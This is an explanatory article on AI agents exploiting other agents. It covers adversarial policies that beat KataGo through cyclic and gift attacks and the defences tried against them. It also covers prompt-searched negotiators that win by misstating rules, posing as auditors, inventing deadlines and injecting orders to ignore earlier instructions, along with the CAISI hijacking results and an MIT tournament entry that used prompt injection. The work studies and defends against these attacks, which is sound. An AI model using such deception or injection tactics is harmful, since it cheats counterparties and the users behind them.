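# How AI agents exploit other AI agents in markets, negotiation, trading and cybersecurity

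## What it means for one agent to exploit another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf to reach a goal. Some agents are language models with tools attached, such as a web browser or a payment account. Others play a single game, or buy and sell in a market. People and companies now use agents to negotiate prices, place trades, shop, guard computer networks and screen visitors to websites. In much of this work, the other party is also an agent, whose owner gains when the first agent does badly.

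An agent can do well against the opponents it usually meets and still lose badly to one that has searched for its weaknesses. The agent under attack is the target. The exploiter is an opponent built, trained or selected to profit from that particular target, and it need not be good at the task in general. Game theory offers ways to measure the damage, and computer security offers ways to describe what an attacker can know and do.

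### Exploitability

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and it is often learned. It takes what the agent has observed so far and returns an action, or probabilities for choosing one at random. The best response to a policy is the opposing policy that earns the most against it.

The clearest case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Such a game has a value, which is the average amount a player can secure by optimal play no matter what the other side does. The exploitability of a policy is then a subtraction:

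exploitability = (average winnings of the best response to the policy) − (value of the game to the player making that response)

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same quantity from the target's side, as the amount by which the target's worst-case result falls short of the game's value, averaged over the two player positions. A policy with zero exploitability is optimal, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing it completely.

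In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a tie, the value of the game is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, earning 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points per game on average. Always playing rock would earn zero, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. Mixing the three moves can't earn more than the best single move, so paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.10.

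The player may never notice the problem. Its average payoff is 0.10 × (s − p), where s and p are the shares of scissors and paper among its opponents' moves. If its opponents play the two equally often, it breaks even, as an optimal player would. If they play scissors more often than paper, it wins more than it loses. Unlike exploitability, average performance depends on which opponents the player faces.

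The exploiter in this example is a bad player overall, because it always plays paper and would lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. Exploiters can also be bad players in much harder games. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a particular target fail through legal moves in a shared environment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one that beats a superhuman Go program but loses to amateurs.

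Tournament results show that an agent can win by a wide margin on average and still lose heavily to one opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which 43 programs from competitions held around 2000 played one another in matches of 1,000 games. Phasenbott won an average of 232 points a match but lost 112 points a match to one of the other programs. Greenberg averaged 288 and lost no more than about 4 points a match to any program in the field.

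The safest policy in rock-paper-scissors is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, in this case a third each for rock, paper and scissors. It averages zero even against weak players, so an agent whose job is to profit from opponents' mistakes has a reason to leave it. The agent then risks developing a pattern that an opponent can find. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used bots that predict an opponent's next move from past sequences and always play the counter to it. An opponent that tracks those bots' own patterns can exploit them fully.

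Poker programs that are almost evenly matched against one another can still be highly exploitable. The three best programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested four competition programs, including that year's second- and third-placed, against an opponent that had access to each program's strategy and used it to work out the probability of every hand the program might hold. They found that all four were exploitable for more than 3 big blinds a hand, whereas a program that folded every hand would lose 0.75. *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship between head-to-head results and exploitability in the limit version of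 the game, which is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

In a large game nobody can compute the true best response, so measured exploitability is only a lower bound. If an exploiter wins 3 big blinds a hand from a poker program, the program can be beaten by at least that much, but if the exploiter wins nothing, a better one might still win. Lisý and Bowling tested their exploiter against a program that represented the cards in unusual detail. The exploiter lost about half a big blind a hand when limited to a few bet sizes, but won 2.4 when given 56 betting options.

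Exploitability also captures only part of an agent's strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

Current language models have this kind of weakness too, and summary statistics can hide it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the version where optimal play is an even split, the models that reasoned before answering chose each option about half the time overall. But they almost always picked whichever option the prompt listed first, and their choices split evenly because Foster varied the order. Gemma 4, playing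 the matching side, picked the first option in all 1,440 of its replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move.

Foster then gave the models a random-number tool and measured how much an opponent could still gain across all versions of the game. He used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's single best choice and scored that choice on the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned roughly 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Against the other two, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

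### Measuring loss in bargaining and trade

Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum. A sale can leave both sides better off, and failed talks can leave both worse off, so the exploiter's gain and the target's loss must be measured separately. There is often no single game value to use as a baseline, either. The exploiter's gain is how much more it earns from the target than an ordinary opponent would in its place. The target's loss is how much less it gets than its outside option, which is what it would have if it refused every deal.

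A bargaining game in *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) shows why both are necessary. Two players divide 100 units, each has a private cost of 30, and both get zero if they never agree. A player's surplus is its share minus its cost, so an even split leaves each with 20. If an exploiter bargains the target down to a share of 35, the exploiter's surplus rises from 20 to 35 and the target's falls to 5, which is still better than no deal. If the target instead accepts a share of 20, the exploiter's surplus is 50 and the target's is −10. The exploiter gains from either deal, but the target should have refused the second.

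Accepting that second offer is a dominated choice, meaning that another available choice would have left the target better off whatever the other party did. Here that choice is refusal, which guarantees zero. Dominated choices are valuable evidence because identifying them requires no theory of how the bargaining should have gone. A surplus of 5 could reflect a weak negotiator or a strong opponent, but there is little doubt that accepting −10 is a mistake.

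The test does not work in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, because a bidder persuaded to offer almost nothing loses the auction and ends with zero, the same as if it had stayed away. For that game, Wang, Politi and colleagues looked at the exploiter's surplus instead. The item was worth 30 to each bidder, so a surplus above 25 meant winning with a bid below 5, which is hard to explain if the rival was bidding sensibly.

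### Outplaying, misleading and hijacking

An exploiter can take a target's money in three quite different ways.

One agent outplays another when it gains only by playing better, without lying to the other agent or giving it orders. For example, a car dealer notices that a customer always offers to meet halfway, so the dealer opens with a higher price. Playing scissors against an opponent who always plays paper is also outplaying.

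Misleading an agent means deliberately giving it a false belief that leads it to act against its own interests. For example, a landlord tells an applicant that three other people want the flat when nobody else does, and the applicant offers extra rent. The applicant is still trying to get a good deal, but is relying on false information.

Hijacking makes the target obey the attacker's instructions. For example, a shopping agent asked to compare kettles might read a customer review that is actually an instruction to the agent, and follow it. Only hijacking is prompt injection, which means placing text where a language-model agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds that the text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

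*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, traces hijacking to an old weakness in computing, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A language-model agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the contents of an email or web page as one combined input, so it has to work out from the text which parts came from the developer.

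Misleading and hijacking can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a false story can also contain an instruction. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts. A workable test is whether the target is pursuing its user's goal on bad information or pursuing the attacker's goal when the damage happens. *AgentLSD* (2026), a system of traps for testing AI security agents, similarly distinguishes traps that try to make an agent follow an instruction from traps that fabricate evidence.

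The distinction matters because a defence against one kind of exploitation may do nothing against another. A filter that looks for smuggled instructions is not designed to stop a lie about rival tenants, and outplaying involves no suspicious text. When Wang, Politi and colleagues ran an automated search for the most profitable approach, the search relied mainly on negotiation tactics such as urgency and invented constraints, and prompt injection played a minor role.

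### What the attacker knows, and whether it adapts

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none, though a black-box attacker may still be able to query the system. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In practice, an attack on a deployed agent depends on whether the attacker can see the agent's internals, query it freely, or only meet it in live play. An attacker who can query the agent freely can try thousands of inputs with nothing at stake. In live play, every attempt may cost money, and a failed one may expose the attacker.

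An exploiter often doesn't need to see its target's internals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues could run their target's neural network on any Go position but could not read its weights, the numbers that training had set. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access. Timbers and colleagues explain that once the target's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the exploiter's environment, like the rules or the board. Finding a best response is then an ordinary learning problem in which the exploiter plays, sees the score, adjusts and plays again, improving against a target that does not change.

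An attacker who can only interact with the target in live play can first develop an attack on a different system. If the attack also works on the target, it is said to transfer. In a common version that NIST describes, the attacker trains a substitute model, develops the attack with full access to that model, and then uses it on the real target. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built, may make substitutes easy to find, since rival products can use the same model.

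Opponents can also be fixed, keeping to one policy whatever the target does, or adaptive, changing their policy in response to what they see, sometimes within a single match. One of the simplest programs in the rock-paper-scissors field plays to beat its opponent's most frequent choice. Against the 40-30-30 player, it would soon settle on paper and gain about 100 points over 1,000 games. Other exploiters adapt between matches, keeping whatever earned more last time. In security, an adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts after seeing how the target or its defence responds.

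Tests with fixed attacks can therefore make an agent seem much safer than it is. CAISI tried to hijack agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

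Simply repeating an attack helps the attacker, because a language model given the same task twice may act differently. Across five harmful tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

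## A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained exploiters against simulated humanoid robots. One exploiter, which had to block a runner, won 86% of its games by falling to the ground and never standing up, while a normal blocker won 47%. The exploiters trained for less than 3% as long as their targets. When the researchers retrained a target to resist one exploiter, the same method produced another that beat the retrained target.

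Those robots were worse at their games than people are, so they may have lost only because they were unskilled. Wang and colleagues tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and first posted their results in 2022. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

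KataGo's neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, the program usually searches ahead, using the network to judge the positions that might follow. KataGo learned mainly by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best human players when it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

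### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers froze one version of KataGo and trained a new, much smaller network by having it play against that version. This exploiter began with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its only special access was to KataGo's network, which it used to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. During a game it could place a stone or pass, like any other player.

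An exploiter that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers first trained theirs against an early, weak version of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the final version, the researchers gradually increased the number of positions that KataGo examined per move.

The first weakness they found was that KataGo, when playing without search, could be led to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The exploiter learned to leave a few stones scattered across areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo judged that it had won and passed, the exploiter passed too, and KataGo scored nothing for the areas that still contained enemy stones. The exploiter won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

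A human player might also pass in such a position, expecting both sides to agree that the scattered stones were dead. But Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's features for playing under human conventions, so it lost under rules it had trained on. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new exploiter against the patched program, which won in a completely different way.

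### How the cyclic attack works

The new exploiter first builds a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from the outside and begins to fill the empty points next to it. If KataGo does nothing, the exploiter eventually captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

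KataGo typically has many chances to escape. For example, it could capture the small group inside the ring, which even an amateur would know to do. Instead it plays elsewhere, and for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often that estimate falls only one move before it loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions until its 26th layer, where a few channels differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed those channels. These findings suggest where the error arises but don't fully explain it.

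The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more than superhuman play requires. The exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Yet one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the same exploiter by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The exploiter assumed its human opponents would play like KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that predicting human moves more accurately would have helped it much.

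### What the attack cost

Training the exploiter took about 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the exploiter used at most about 14% as much. An earlier version of the exploiter had used 7.6% as much and already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

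These percentages overstate how much the exploiter had to practise. It played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but its later games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so many positions in each one.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

Wang and colleagues then tried the exploiter on two other strong Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The exploiter still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it often predicted the other programs' moves wrongly.

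The attack transferred much better when a person played it. A Go expert on the team studied the exploiter's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the online server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. The expert also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

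The trap can close slowly. In one game against the expert, KataGo was examining 100,000 positions per move. By move 36 the expert had built the inner group, by move 95 had made completing the ring advantageous for KataGo, and by move 122 had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of the stones in that part of the board.

Other players have since used the attack successfully against several more programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt. They had to understand the idea and adapt it, because the trained exploiter transferred poorly to other programs.

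### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the new version, examining 32 positions per move, won all 50 games against the original exploiter. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

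Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this defence, along with two defences of their own. For each defended program, they trained new exploiters with the earlier method:

| Target | Type of attack | Positions the target examined per move | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
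| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

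The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier exploiter from which the new one started. Tseng and colleagues used the same method but put the original exploiter at 10% of its target's compute instead of 14%, because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

The first defence, practising from positions that contained rings, stopped the original exploiter completely. But one of the new exploiters found an attack that didn't involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position makes that recapture illegal, and the exploiter uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

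In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the program's training. By May, the gift attack had stopped working altogether, and the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older exploiter to the May version with 293 GPU-days of extra training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. This produced the exploiter that won 75% of its games.

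The second defence automated this contest. The researchers trained KataGo against the current exploiter, trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat all the exploiters it had trained against, as long as it searched at least a little. It still lost to new exploiters, though it was harder to beat when it searched a lot. One exploiter won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another exploiter, trained for longer, won 59% at 4,096 positions and 42% at 65,536.

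This defence also made KataGo weaker. When each side searched 4,096 positions per move, the hardened KataGo lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually let a defender train against enough of them to be safe.

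The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at about the level of top human professionals when it examined 32,768 positions per move.

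The original exploiter, which had not trained against the new transformer program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. After further training against it, the exploiter won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Here the exploiter had used more than four times as much compute as its target in total, mostly because the target's training was so short. The further training alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the target.

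This rules out convolution as the only cause. Self-play remains a possible cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges. Network design could still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two types of network, which Tseng and colleagues call more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

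The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024. Larger KataGo networks had begun to come out by then, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a later version since, so as of late 2026 it is uncertain how well the latest Go programs would resist a newly trained exploiter.

The results from Go support three claims that can be tested in markets, negotiation and computer security. An agent can be far better than any human at a task and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. Training that opponent can take much less computation than training the agent, especially when the attacker starts from an earlier exploiter. An agent trained to resist every known attack may still be vulnerable to new ones, including close variants of those it has learned to stop.

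## Language-model negotiators against an opponent trained for profit

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). When such an agent is a language model, its prompt specifies the subject of the negotiation and the agent's goals. Someone who wants to beat it can write a prompt for an opponent, rewrite it many times and keep the versions that earn the most. They don't have to train a neural network, as the Go researchers did.

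Wang, Politi and colleagues used this kind of search in *Profit is the Red Team*, the study behind the bargaining example in the first section, to look for a profitable opponent against each of six language models. In the game where two players divide 100 units, all six models averaged less than they would have received by refusing every offer.

### Searching for a profitable prompt

The attacker in every experiment was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its plain starting prompt gave the rules, its private value and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The target had the same kind of prompt, which didn't change during the search. A search program wrote three variants of the attacker's prompt, tested each in several games against the target and ranked them by average profit. It kept up to four of the best, wrote three variants of each and repeated the process, for five rounds and at most about 60 prompts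 in all.

The program received only the profit figure. It had no list of known attacks, and no second model judged whether a message was deceptive. The program kept a prompt if it raised profit, whether through a lie, a hidden instruction or honest hard bargaining. After each search, the researchers compared 20 games played with the original prompt to 20 played with the best one.

They used four games, each lasting at most ten turns:

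- In the ultimatum game, two players divide 100 units under the rules described earlier.
- In the trade game, a buyer who values an item at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40.
- In the funding game, two players each choose a contribution to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If they contribute too little, both get their money back.
- In the sealed-bid auction, which also appeared earlier, the item is worth 30 to each bidder.

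In the first three games, an efficient deal gives the players 40 to share. The target can always guarantee itself at least zero by refusing the deal or contributing nothing.

### Deals worse than no deal

These are the average results in the ultimatum game. The last column shows how the targets did after the researchers added defensive rules to their prompts.

| Target | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after the search | Target's surplus against that attacker | Target's surplus with defensive rules |
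|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker, GPT-5.2, earned little more than the 20 it would get from an even split. It gained its lead over the other models only after the search had found a prompt that worked on each target, so it was not simply a better bargainer.

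GPT-OSS-120B did worst. The attacker's surplus of 65 means it took 95 of the 100 units. GPT-OSS-120B kept the other 5, which left it with a surplus of −25 after its cost of 30.

For the first five targets, the two players' surpluses add up to 40, so every game must have ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2, they add up to only 26. If both figures describe the same 20 games, then 13 of them (26/40) ended in a deal, and the other seven left both sides with zero. The attacker must then have earned about 60 per deal, and the target about −20. GPT-5.2 avoided some bad deals, but the ones it accepted were worse than MiniMax-M2.5's. Kimi-K2 accepted a deal every time and lost far less.

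The paper's confidence intervals support this reading, although they seem to be mislabeled. The paper describes GPT-5.2's 95% interval, 25.28 to 52.92, as an interval for the attacker's gain, but that gain was 18.85, which is outside the interval. The interval makes sense if it is for the attacker's final surplus, which was 39.10. Thirteen deals worth about 60 each and seven failures would produce an interval of roughly 25 to 53.

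The same pattern appeared in the other games. In the trade game, where the attacker was the buyer, five of the six targets sold at a loss on average. GPT-OSS-120B sold the item for about 20, half its cost. In the funding game, the attacker paid nothing in any of its 20 games against GPT-OSS-120B, which covered the full cost of 100 for a project worth 70 to it. In the auction, the attacker's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B was 29.15 out of a possible 30, so it won the item for less than 1 on average. GPT-5.2 was the hardest target in the trade game and the auction, but the attacker still roughly doubled its own profit against that model.

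Models can appear much less exploitable in tests against ordinary opponents. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language models, none of which had been optimised by a search like this one. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. GPT-5.2 was one of the stronger models in that study, yet it seems to have accepted a losing deal in about two-thirds of its ultimatum games against the optimised attacker. The contracts were more complicated than the ultimatum game, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, a low rate of bad deals with ordinary partners is weak evidence that a model would resist an optimised opponent.

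### How the attacker persuaded its targets

Wang, Politi and colleagues grouped the attacker's messages by similarity to see what the search had found. Many of the messages misstated the rules to the target. For example, in the ultimatum game, the attacker claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, which made a terrible offer look generous. In other games it posed as an auditor or an official running the test, and warned of penalties for bidding too high or bargaining for too long. It also invented deadlines, competing offers and limits on what it could pay.

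The targets had the real rules in their own prompts, so they could have checked many of these claims. Calculating the surplus from an offer takes one subtraction, but the targets apparently did not reliably do it and trust the result over an official-sounding message from the other side.

Most of these messages mislead the target rather than hijack it. But injected orders appeared in all four games, and in every game except the auction, they included orders to ignore earlier instructions or strategy. A fake notice from the organisers can both mislead and hijack, since it combines a false claim about the rules with an order to accept. The groups describe the messages but don't measure how much each kind earned, so we can't tell from them how much profit would remain if a filter removed every injected instruction.

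Some of the attacker's messages were ordinary offers, such as an even split or a small increase each time the target lowered its price. A defence that looks only for suspicious wording would correctly let these through, but it would also let through a polite lie about a rival supplier.

An attacker can also train the model itself instead of searching for better prompts. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model trained to negotiate, with its own profit as the reward, outperformed much larger models.

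### Writing rules from past losses

The researchers then used the attacker's successes to protect its targets. They collected the bargaining episodes, across all three games, in which a target ended below zero, and the auction episodes in which the attacker's surplus reached at least 25. They gave each target model its worst episodes and asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of general rules. They then put those rules at the start of the target's prompt and had it play the same attacker again.

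In the ultimatum game, every target's average result rose above zero, and GPT-OSS-120B improved the most, from −25 to 7. Average results also became positive in the trade and funding games, and in the auction the attacker no longer won with a surplus of 25 or more. These large improvements took few resources and no change to the model's weights.

Even with the rules, the best average was GPT-5.2's 9.30, less than half of the 20 that an even split would give. An average this low could reflect poor deals, failed talks, or both. The comparison doesn't measure whether a warier target starts to turn down good offers from honest partners, which would hurt a company that wants to buy things.

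This test's main weakness is that the attacker stayed the same. The patched KataGo also beat the exploiter that had prompted the patch, then lost to new ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues say that their hardened targets held up well in most settings when they reran the search, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and defence. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures.

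Rules may work better here than in Go, because a few lines of ordinary code can make a negotiator refuse any deal that leaves it below its outside option, whatever the other side says. There is no comparably simple rule for determining which groups of stones are safe in Go. But the negotiator's check needs a reliable figure for what the deal is worth, and it only prevents deals that are worse than refusing. An attacker could still push the target down to a surplus of 1.

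### Strategies that no human would fall for

Rules drawn from past losses depend on which attacks caused those losses. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) looked for attacks that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. They had found that language models asked for manipulative tactics mostly produced textbook ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. To get stranger ideas, they had a model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to bargaining, into about a dozen negotiating strategies, which produced roughly 30,000 in total.

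One buyer, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, claims that its payment software has reached a mathematical limit and cannot offer more. Another, based on an article that mentioned rising seas after the last ice age, presents a low offer as a rescue boat. A human seller probably wouldn't take either buyer seriously.

The researchers tried the strategies in a small market for coffee beans. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. They have five turns to agree. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, played the buyer throughout.

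When GPT-5 bargained with itself for 1,000 rounds without any special strategy, both sides gained every time. When the buyer used the generated strategies, the seller made a loss in 0.5% of interactions if it was GPT-5, 0.2% if it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 17.1% if it was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. In some games Qwen3-4B lost nearly everything it had. The strategies seem to have caused GPT-5's losses, because if it made a loss 0.5% of the time without them, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 1,000 rounds.

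Huang and colleagues suggest that the strategies work because they are unlike anything in the models' safety training. People write most of the text that models learn from, judge their answers and design the tests, so models learn to resist manipulation that works on people. The sellers did resist standard tactics, and often named them in their reasoning. Similarly, one leading model in the team's earlier Magentic Marketplace experiments was nearly immune to hand-written prompt injections.

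This explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. Searching thousands of conventional strategies might also turn up a few that work, so a fair test would compare the odd strategies with an equally large and varied set of conventional ones. The study reports no loss rate for such a set.

### Why the average loss rate understates the risk

The seller makes a loss in 0.5% of interactions, but that figure is an average over many different strategies, most of which an attacker would never use twice.

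Suppose an attacker has 1,000 strategies with an average success rate of 0.5%. Each strategy might work once in every 200 attempts, or five might work every time and the other 995 never. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the five can make the seller lose money on every sale. Huang and colleagues don't report success rates for individual strategies, so their results could fit either case or anything in between.

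An attacker can test whether a successful strategy is reliable or was merely lucky by replaying it, since a lucky one will usually fail when repeated. If the attacker can buy a copy of the target model and practise on it, failed attempts use only computing time.

Retrying helps an attacker even if every strategy is equally weak. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one sale at a loss. A real seller might notice a customer who keeps coming back with strange stories, but an attacker with many accounts could spread the attempts across them.

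Exploitability depends on the best response, so a tester who wants to measure it has to select the most successful strategies from one set of games. The tester would then measure their loss rate in new games, because a strategy that did best among many probably had some luck. Foster took the same precaution in the matching-pennies experiments. Wang, Politi and colleagues also played their 20 final games after the search had finished, which is one reason their results look much worse for the targets than Microsoft's.

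Huang and colleagues promised that their next release would measure how well agents resist these attacks. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, also from Microsoft Research, tests agents that arrange meetings and negotiate purchases for a user. It scores them on how much value they secure and whether they act carefully, and some of their opponents may be hostile. It overlaps with the coffee-bean experiment but is a more general test of negotiating for a user. There seem to be no published results for the profit search or the Wikipedia strategies against the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The figures here describe older models, and newer ones may well do better.

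### Manipulation in an open tournament

In both of these studies, researchers built the attacks. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) instead reports on an online contest that MIT researchers ran in February 2025, in which people were simply trying to win. The researchers invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

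Inject+Voss, one of the entries that captured the most value for itself, used prompt injection to get the other agent to disclose the offers it was prepared to make. If the other agent then proposed something less generous, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The prompt injection was hijacking, but the question was an ordinary bargaining tactic used with knowledge of what the other agent would offer. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a human would probably have recognised the request for private information as inappropriate.

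Inject+Voss did not win overall. The organisers also had agents rate how satisfied they were with the other side after each negotiation, and Inject+Voss finished in about the bottom eighth on that measure. Low ratings hurt it only through the scoring rules, because each negotiation was a one-off and no agent could refuse to deal with it again or warn others. The prospect of repeat business might discourage this kind of exploitation among regular suppliers, but a stranger who wants one good deal has little reason to care about a bad rating.

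Agents whose prompts stressed firmness claimed more when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. Friendly agents did better on average, mainly because their talks broke down less often, though they tended to earn slightly less from each deal. An exploiter therefore has to press hard enough to profit without driving the target away. The profit search accounts for this automatically, since a prompt that ends too many talks gets a low score.

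The entry that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations used a prompt that made the agent work out its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before making an offer, and keep that reasoning hidden. The other agents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score. This suggests that an agent can guard its private information without being unpleasant to negotiate with, although Vaccaro and colleagues did not test which parts of the prompt were responsible for these results.

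### Knowing what the other side wants

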